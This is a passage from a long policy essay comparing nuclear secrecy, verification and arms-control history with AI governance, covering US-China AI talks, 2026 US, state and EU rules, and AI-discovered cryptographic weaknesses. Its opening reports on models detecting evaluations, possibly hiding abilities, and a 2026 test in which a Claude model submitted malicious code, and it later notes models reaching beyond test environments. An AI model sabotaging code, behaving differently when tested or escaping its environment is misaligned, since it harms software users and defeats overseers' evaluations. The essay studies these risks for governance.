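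Seismologists can calibrate their instruments on explosions of known yield and state the smallest explosion that a network would detect. AI evaluators can't do the equivalent of either with much confidence. If a model breaks into a well-protected test system, that is good evidence that it can break into similar systems. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more computing time.

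A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, whereas rock carries seismic waves the same way whether or not anyone is recording them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

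Models have become much more capable since then, and the problem now affects official tests. In one such test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published that October, reports that the newer models attacked less often, but that their output more often included statements that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they are safer, or only because they detected the test.

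In international evaluations, inspectors must also make sure they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the model and the test inside a protected area of a chip, where neither side can see the other's secrets, much like the sealed boxes for checking warheads. The inspectors could then confirm that the weights matched those the laboratory was using, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded government. Even a perfectly secure test would give the wrong result if the model hid its abilities.

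### Would an IAEA for AI work?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders have cited the IAEA as an example for AI. The agency's bookkeeping is the part of its work that would transfer best. Inspectors could register advanced chips, visit the data centers that hold them and compare what they found with each country's declarations. They could start with simple methods and add better ones as engineers developed them.

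Setting the limits would be much harder. The IAEA has kept the same significant quantities for decades, while an AI agency would have to revise its thresholds at least every year, and each revision would help some countries and hurt others. The agency would also need technical staff who could keep up with frontier AI without working for the laboratories. The American plan of 1946 warned that inspectors who only policed others would fall behind, and the danger looks greater in AI, where the laboratories can pay far more than any international agency.

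AI Frontiers makes a more basic objection. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. It also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. An agency could not easily define the AI counterpart of a nuclear-weapon state. The essay prefers bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that everybody uses.

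Standards would suit most uses of AI. Countries follow aviation rules largely because they want their aircraft to land abroad, and the organization that sets those rules does not have to detect secret operations. But a government that feared a rival's hidden training run would also want inspections. These could be narrower in scope than the IAEA's, checking a few rules for the largest projects in the few countries able to run them.

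Those countries are also why the nuclear model fits badly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from the safeguards it imposes on its other members, and the IAEA has never had to verify how many weapons the United States or the Soviet Union was building. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, because exempting either would make the agreement pointless. Its inspectors would need access to the most valuable commercial sites in both countries.

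Other countries would want something in return. Hatz describes a proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which participating governments would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that did not take part. This resembles the treaty's bargain over civilian nuclear technology, and critics likewise complain that it would let a club of advanced states make its own advantage permanent. According to one study in Hatz's review, the major powers are unlikely to agree on anything so broad until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

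### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that would have to go first, agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that Washington could learn from the talks about China's progress and weaknesses. In September, officials from the two countries held what the Chinese commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

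Later that month, at the White House, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The White House said both leaders had accepted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's statement, however, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

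*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be the closest they have come to a technical agenda. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also needs some agreement on what counts as an incident, which depends on the same unsettled measurements as everything else.

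When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's account of his interview gives no method for checking that agreement and mentions no exchange on testing. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

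These talks differ greatly from the 1958 Geneva conference, where scientists from both sides spent a summer on a defined technical question. A treasury secretary has been the main public voice on the American side, and at least the first session took place within trade talks. Experts also meet unofficially. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, has spent seven years in a private dialogue on AI and national security, which he discusses in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Unofficial meetings of scientists helped prepare for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but governments then took up the work.

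Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime, which reduce risks through openness without requiring countries to accept limits. The incident channel is one such measure. These measures also need less precise verification than formal limits, which suits the tools available now. Formal limits would take longer to negotiate and might be out of date by the time anyone signed them. The test-ban talks that began in 1958 took five years to produce a partial treaty. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year for that long, a capability that required 10^26 operations at the start would require about 10^22 at the end, so a threshold set at 10^26 would no longer cover it.

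## Nuclear secrecy, scientific advice and sharing with rivals

Governments controlled what scientists could tell them about nuclear weapons, what officials could tell each other, and what reached rival countries. These controls did not always work as planned. American leaders sometimes lacked facts that Soviet spies had already sent to Moscow, and American and Soviet scientists sometimes talked more freely with each other than with their own officials.

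### Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet

Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret before any government did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it from being published. In early 1939, after the discovery of fission, he asked colleagues in the United States and France not to publish how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. If that number was well above one, a chain reaction was probably possible.

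Szilard's plan needed every capable laboratory to cooperate. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question in New York, reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. In April the group reported about 3.5 neutrons per fission (the modern figure is about 2.4). Within days two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive.

A second attempt, in 1940, went better. American physicists set up a committee that asked authors and journals to hold back papers on fission, and most did. Fermi and Szilard withheld their finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists got a worse result from impure graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much the missing paper mattered. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western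 journals no longer carried anything on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

By then the Army was taking control of secrecy. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering public terms of surrender. Security rules required them to send it through the Army. General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, held it until 1 August, and it never reached Truman.

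### Restricted Data

On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project. Groves wanted to make clear what people could discuss before journalists and thousands of former employees decided for themselves. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve. Groves thought only the most technical details needed protection. His critics replied that knowing just the general outline could save a rival a lot of time, and the historian Michael Gordin thinks they were more right than wrong.

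Congress restricted nuclear information much more tightly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The law put the bomb program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. Restricted Data is what lawyers call "born secret". It is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from library books, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The act also stopped the sharing of nuclear information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs.

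The commission applied the rule even to facts already in print. In 1950 it stopped the presses at Scientific American, which was about to publish Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and had 3,000 copies burned. Bethe thought everything in the article was public knowledge. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block an article in The Progressive, a small political magazine, whose author had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other papers printed similar material, so no higher court has ruled on whether it can control an idea that a citizen thought of independently.

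### Scientists on the inside

With so much of the subject secret, a scientist who wanted to give informed advice needed a security clearance and a seat on a committee. These were the most important American bodies:

| Body | Members | What they could see | Who could ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, from 1947 | Nine civilians chosen by the president, mostly leading scientists from the wartime project | The Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work | The commission and the president |
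| President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957 to 1973 | About 18 scientists and engineers, mostly from universities | Secret material from across the government, including intelligence | The president, who could also abolish it |
| JASON, from 1960 | A few dozen academic scientists, who choose their own new members | Whatever the sponsor of a study, usually the Pentagon, shows them | The sponsor, which can shelve the report |

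JASON's members were part-time and had careers elsewhere, so they were free to give unwelcome answers. In 1967 four of them studied whether tactical nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam and concluded that using them would be a mistake. The Pentagon kept the study secret for more than 30 years, so nobody knows whether it changed any minds. JASON's advice had a clearer effect in 1995, when the group concluded that the United States could maintain its weapons without nuclear tests. Days later, President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on tests of any size.

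Confidentiality also made it hard for advisers to correct officials who misrepresented their advice. A chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book, describes how officials publicly misrepresented what their advisers had told them about missile defense. Advisers who corrected the record risked breaking secrecy rules or losing their access.

Richard Garwin took that risk after leading a 1969 White House review of a planned supersonic airliner. The White House did not release his unfavorable report, and he then testified against the plane in Congress, using only public information. He was also criticizing the administration's missile defenses, and Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* describes the conflict that followed. In 1973 President Nixon abolished the whole Science Advisory Committee.

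### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

After the first Soviet nuclear test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The committee met at the end of October 1949, two months after the test, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as chair. All eight members present, including Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi, advised against an all-out effort.

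Part of their case was technical. Nobody had a design that would clearly work, and the best candidate might need a lot of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that the commission would have to make in reactors. One neutron can make one atom of either tritium, with a mass of 3, or plutonium, with a mass of 239. Each kilogram of tritium would therefore mean making about 80 fewer kilograms of plutonium, enough for 13 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Even so, the committee thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

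The rest was moral and political. Six members warned that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a major test by any country that broke the pledge.

The commission split three to two in favor of the committee's advice. Truman met his senior advisers for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and approved the work. The public could not weigh the committee's reasons at the time because the government did not release the committee's report until 1974.

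The committee was right to doubt the existing design. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that it would need far more tritium than its supporters had thought and might not work. Early the next year Ulam and Edward Teller found a much better approach. Oppenheimer, who later called it "technically sweet", stopped opposing the project. Bethe also had doubts about the weapon, but in *The Secret Hans* Garwin (2006) recalls working with him at Los Alamos that summer to find out whether it could be built. The United States exploded a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The committee's five-year estimate had held up, but only because Ulam and Teller had since found the new approach.

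Gorelik (2020), a historian of Soviet physics, separates the question of whether engineers could build the hydrogen bomb from whether the United States urgently needed it. Bethe and Teller disagreed about both, but physicists had special authority only on the first. The evidence on the second is still divided. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could safely have waited, because it would have caught up before a Soviet hydrogen bomb made much difference. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both may have been right, since waiting could have been safe even if Stalin misread it.

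### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

In November 1953 William Borden, a lawyer who had been the chief aide to Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Borden had wanted more and bigger bombs for years. His evidence was mostly Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and his resistance to the hydrogen bomb, and the FBI already had nearly all of it. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the following month.

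A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's main lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room during secret testimony. The FBI was also listening to his conversations with Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the decision four to one. It cited his associations and "fundamental defects" of character, and said his opinions on the bomb had played no part.

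Many scientists didn't believe that. Oppenheimer was by then only a consultant, and his contract expired the next day, so the government could have stopped using him without a hearing. Rabi told the board, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." The lesson for other advisers seemed to be that unpopular advice could count against them years later. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

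Scientists kept advising the government after the case. Three years later, after the shock of Sputnik, the president gave them their own committee in the White House, and several of its members went on to oppose weapons that the armed services wanted. But he had chosen its members, and none of them had a public following like Oppenheimer's.

### What officials kept from each other

Truman knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project when he became president in April 1945, and Groves and the secretary of war briefed him fully two weeks later. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on the British and American work since 1941. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Alex Wellerstein, who says that one of the main purposes of the security system was to keep the project secret from Congress and the public. Groves feared that politicians would discover the budget and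 cut it off, and he was much more successful at keeping the project secret from Congress than from the Soviet Union.

After the war, most of the people who had to plan around the number of American atomic bombs were not allowed to know it. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, which draws on the historian David Rosenberg and on McGeorge Bundy, reports that top officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission remained unaware of the figure as the stockpile grew. In April 1947 the commissioners left the number out of their written report to Truman and told him aloud. The United States had about a dozen bombs, none of them ready to use. For more than a year, American diplomats had been confronting the Soviet Union with a much weaker arsenal than most of them supposed.

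In the 1950s, the Strategic Air Command made its war plans with little outside scrutiny, while the US stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons to 18,000 by 1960. Civilians gave the planners no war aims from which anyone could work out how many weapons were enough. The planners also did not account for many known effects of nuclear explosions, such as fire. RAND analysts found problems with the command's strategy of attacking Soviet forces, but the command did not share its intelligence with them, so it could dismiss their objections as uninformed.

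In November 1960 Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha to examine the first combined war plan. Kistiakowsky reported that it assigned far more weapons than its targets required. Eisenhower told an aide that the findings frightened the devil out of him, but he had two months left in office and approved the plan.

Secrecy contributed to the size of the arsenal by excluding people who might have objected, though competition for money among the services and a generous Congress also contributed. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* accepts that dividing up secrets limits the damage a single spy can do. But it criticizes the government for dividing them by service and agency, so that several groups planned the same war separately and nobody qualified checked the whole. A better arrangement would give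 a small number of people all the facts and let them argue. Intelligence may have had a similar problem. Nancy Gallagher, one of the reviewers in the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, suggests that Groves and others kept up the belief that Soviet progress was slow because it supported their case for competing with Moscow instead of cooperating.

### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union got the design of the American plutonium bomb from two physicists at Los Alamos who did not know about each other. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had come with the British team. Ted Hall was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944, and he said he did not want the Soviet Union to face blackmail after the war. Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees were spies, but they gave the Soviets about 10,000 pages.

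They also weakened the controls on uranium. The United States and Britain had been buying up the world's best ore, which made it harder for the Soviet Union to enrich enough uranium for a simple bomb. It could make plutonium from the poorer ore it had, but a plutonium bomb needs a much harder design, in which explosives squeeze the metal evenly from all sides. The stolen drawings supplied that design, and the first Soviet bomb copied it.

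David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet program, estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. They tested one in August 1949, so by his estimate espionage saved them two to three years at most. Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because the scientists checked everything they received in case it was false. He accepts that it reduced uncertainty, which mattered to people who expected Stalin to have them shot if the test failed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides with Holloway, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, though Holloway's figure is a historian's judgment that no one can test.

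Getting the bomb two or three years sooner may have mattered to the Soviet Union. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, and the essay argues that he changed his mind partly because he now had the bomb. The communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea also influenced him. Applying this history to AI, the essay argues that spies would gain most if progress depended on a few ideas that fit on a page, and less if it depended mainly on money, chips and scale. The hardest thing to steal would be a good researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying.

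### Pugwash

Scientists also talked openly with their rivals. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later 22 of them, from ten countries, gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to the meetings that followed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, ran the organization for years. He and the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

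People attended the Pugwash meetings as individuals, so they could try out ideas that no diplomat could safely raise. The Soviet government chose who attended from its side, and some members of Congress dismissed the meetings as Soviet propaganda. But ideas could still reach both governments, because the Soviet delegates reported to their leaders and many of the Americans had advised the White House. At a meeting in London in September 1962, scientists from both countries proposed placing sealed, automatic seismic stations on each other's territory to help monitor a test ban. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December, offering three stations. The Americans considered three far too few, and the proposal did not produce a treaty.

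### Locks for a rival's bombs

A government may want a rival to have certain technology. A permissive action link, for example, is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. The United States also had reason to want Soviet weapons locked, because it would suffer if a Soviet officer launched a missile without orders. But explaining a lock in detail can reveal how the weapon works and how to bypass the lock, and it may help the rival keep more weapons ready to fire.

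Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares American decisions of this kind in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). In the early 1960s officials described the general idea of the locks publicly, hoping the Soviet Union would copy it. In the 1990s the United States gave Russia extensive help protecting and transporting warheads, but turned down Chinese requests for detailed help with locks. After 2001 it gave Pakistan training and security equipment but withheld the locks.

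Ding attributes this pattern more to the technology and the scientists than to friendly relations, which do not fully explain it because the Soviet Union was the main enemy in 1962 and Pakistan was a partner in 2001. A simple idea can be explained in a speech, but a complex system requires long discussions between specialists, who have to know what they can say without giving away a design. American and Russian weapon scientists had worked side by side in the joint test measurements of 1988, and their laboratories began regular visits in 1992. American and Chinese scientists had much less experience of each other, and their exchanges stopped in 1999 after accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. Sharing with Pakistan was also difficult because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping it with nuclear weapons and Pakistani officers worried that an American lock might contain a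 hidden switch.

The Chinese contacts have since partly revived, without the governments taking part. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has derailed official talks on nuclear security. In July 2026 it helped hold a meeting of experts at a training center near Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example to AI. Washington might again want, for its own sake, to make a competitor safer, but helping to make a model safe could also make it more capable. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss risk management procedures and incident reporting than technical matters. If Ding is right, however, later technical cooperation would depend on experts who already knew each other.

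### Whether the advisers restrained the arms race

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, rejects the usual flattering history of these scientists in his book *Strange Stability* (2025). In that history, they saw the danger early, invented arms control and held back the generals. Wilson calls it a myth that consoled people who wanted to believe that somebody inside the system was keeping it under control.

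Wilson first challenges the theory of strategic stability, the condition in which neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. Arms controllers presented it as following from the logic of the weapons. In an extract from the book, Wilson argues that "stability" was a borrowed metaphor, as "deterrence" was. He traces "deterrence" to criminology and says lawyers such as Senator Brien McMahon brought it into nuclear policy around 1951. He explains in Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) that strategists wanted to protect their bombers and missiles before they had a theory of stability, and afterward used the theory flexibly to justify policies they liked for other reasons.

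Wilson says that many of the best-known theorists who advised governments also consulted for weapons companies, and that their advice always called for more research and development. Matias quotes Wilson's name for this, the "doctrine of development without deployment", which allowed scientists to oppose building a weapon while the money for studying it continued. The theorists also worked hard to argue that disarmament was utopian, because nobody could verify it and the first country to rearm would have an advantage. Wilson points out that this conclusion suited the laboratories and contractors they worked with. He suspects that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential advisers of this kind, which is a reason to ask who pays the AI company staff who advise governments.

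Two older studies give the scientists much more credit. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a small group of American strategists and scientists worked out the main ideas of arms control in the late 1950s, carried them into the Kennedy administration and spread them to Moscow. He considered the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 their greatest success. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), used Soviet sources to study the Soviet side of this exchange. He found that Western scientists gave Soviet colleagues arguments for limiting tests and missile defenses, which those colleagues took to their leaders. Soviet scientists had difficulty reaching leaders, but a leader who was convinced could change policy quickly, whereas American scientists could reach many more officials, any of whom might block their proposals.

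Wilson and these two authors disagree more about what to compare the outcome with than about what happened. The treaty did stop a race to build nationwide defenses, and the advisers, working inside the government, had helped to stop earlier systems, as *Stopping Sentinel* notes. That is a real achievement compared with an unlimited arms race, but a much smaller one compared with disarmament. The agreements of those years allowed the number of American strategic warheads to roughly double in the decade after 1970. A letter in Physics Today's *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race* objects that the scientists' own histories give too little credit to Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush, under whom the large cuts began.

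Wilson's evidence about particular people is heavily disputed. In January 2026 he published an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on how Bethe and Garwin had contributed to the missile defense system they publicly criticized. The Bulletin ran four replies, one by Garwin's son. The historian Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, checked Wilson's documents and thought Wilson had distorted several of them. For example, the president's science advisers wrote in 1960 that there "may be" valid arguments for a certain step, and Wilson left out the "may be". Garwin told every senator in July 1969 that he had contributed to the ideas behind the system he was opposing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he concealed his role. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin, an IBM employee, consulted for any outside weapons contractor after about 1952.

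The most revealing document is an October 1965 report by a panel of the president's advisers. Wilson stresses that it recommended further design work on missile defense. Bernstein stresses an early passage, omitted from Wilson's article, which warned that deploying a defense might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage". He thinks the panel may have offered the Army research money as a compromise to avoid deployment. If so, the advisers accepted development as a concession, whereas Wilson thinks they wanted development without deployment all along. The report fits both readings, and choosing between them would require the members' private letters. Bernstein says the government has now closed Bethe's archived papers to researchers on national security grounds.

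## What AI laboratories tell governments and what fuller sharing would require

Bethe and Garwin needed the government's permission to see the weapons secrets they advised on, whereas officials need a company's permission to see an unreleased frontier AI model, because no federal law obliges laboratories to show them one. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to impose a weaker obligation, which required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order about 15 months later, when he returned to office in January 2025.

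### The federal arrangements in 2026

Trump set up his own arrangement on 2 June 2026 by signing the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires several agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The order rules out any mandatory license or approval.

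Trump's executive order on government access to frontier AI models counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. That release normally comes before the public one, so officials might see a model well before the public does. Some summaries, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), instead count the 30 days back from public release.

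Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That draft proposed a 90-day window, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) think that even the weaker order he signed creates a significant system for reviewing models. But WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* stresses that the government cannot veto a release. WilmerHale's lawyers expected companies to negotiate over what they would submit, who would see it, and how officials would protect trade secrets and model weights.

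The order has two large gaps. Its tests cover only cyber abilities, so they would not show how much AI research a laboratory has automated, the information that matters most for the proposed deterrence between AI projects. The 30-day review window also opens only if a laboratory plans to release a model, so a laboratory could use one internally for a year, perhaps to help build the next, without a review.

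Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were attacking the strategy as "ad-hoc". The government has not published the framework, so outsiders can't check what the companies have agreed to share. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Despite the agreement, the White House cyber office later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

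In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. No public criteria determine which companies become trusted partners, a status that gives them early access to the strongest models. Liu suggests having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already do classified work for these agencies and do not depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, so they would be less independent of the government than of the companies.

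On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on each model, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duties and does not require the reports to go to a public agency. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Three of the six companies, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

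The Commerce Department's own testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had voluntary agreements with several leading developers before the June order. In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

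The government also has trouble bringing its own experts together. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found that CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, had no visible part in the latest White House AI security project. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration in October for mandatory federal standards and independent testing.

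### State and European duties

State laws are stricter. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The largest companies must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have found in using their models internally.

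New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law starts at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Congress could still weaken the state rules. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

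The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the computation used to train a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations. It must also test the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code to run its own evaluation. These duties apply to American companies too, but mainly for models they offer in Europe.

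### What happened when AI found weak cryptography

In late 2026 the companies had to decide how to report a discovery with obvious military value. Encryption and digital signatures on the internet depend on mathematical problems that are too hard for existing computers to solve. A large enough quantum computer could break many of today's systems, if anyone builds one. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, chosen because they should resist quantum computers too.

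On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, one of the post-quantum methods, so that others could scrutinize it. It had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government. Two days later the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement about other "recent discoveries" by AI companies, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. Those discoveries affected some cryptography already in use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

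The NSA issued a separate, more alarming notice that day, telling operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that the agency had warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged everyone that same day to adopt post-quantum methods as soon as possible.

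The advice was also inconsistent about whether operators could rely on RSA in the short term. The NSA's guidance suggested larger versions of existing methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap where operators could not yet upgrade. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told organizations to assume that anything using RSA could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Prince said he had been briefed on "something" but could not give all the details.

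Officials did not say in their notices that anyone had broken an encryption protocol, but Tangermann's (2026) article was headlined *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

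Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had found the weaknesses to the NSA. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. The agency's post *Cryptographic agility* (NCSC, 2026) calmly advised organizations to keep pace with faster progress in cryptography.

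European Union countries worried that Washington was not giving them full information, according to *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (Зеркало.az, 2026), which relayed a Politico report. Their officials had to assess the risk and reassure the public with little reliable information. A few days later, *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) described a fear that Europe would have to let American intelligence agencies judge the security of its systems.

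The companies confirmed their role only on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported the weaknesses. They also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum methods to the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent.

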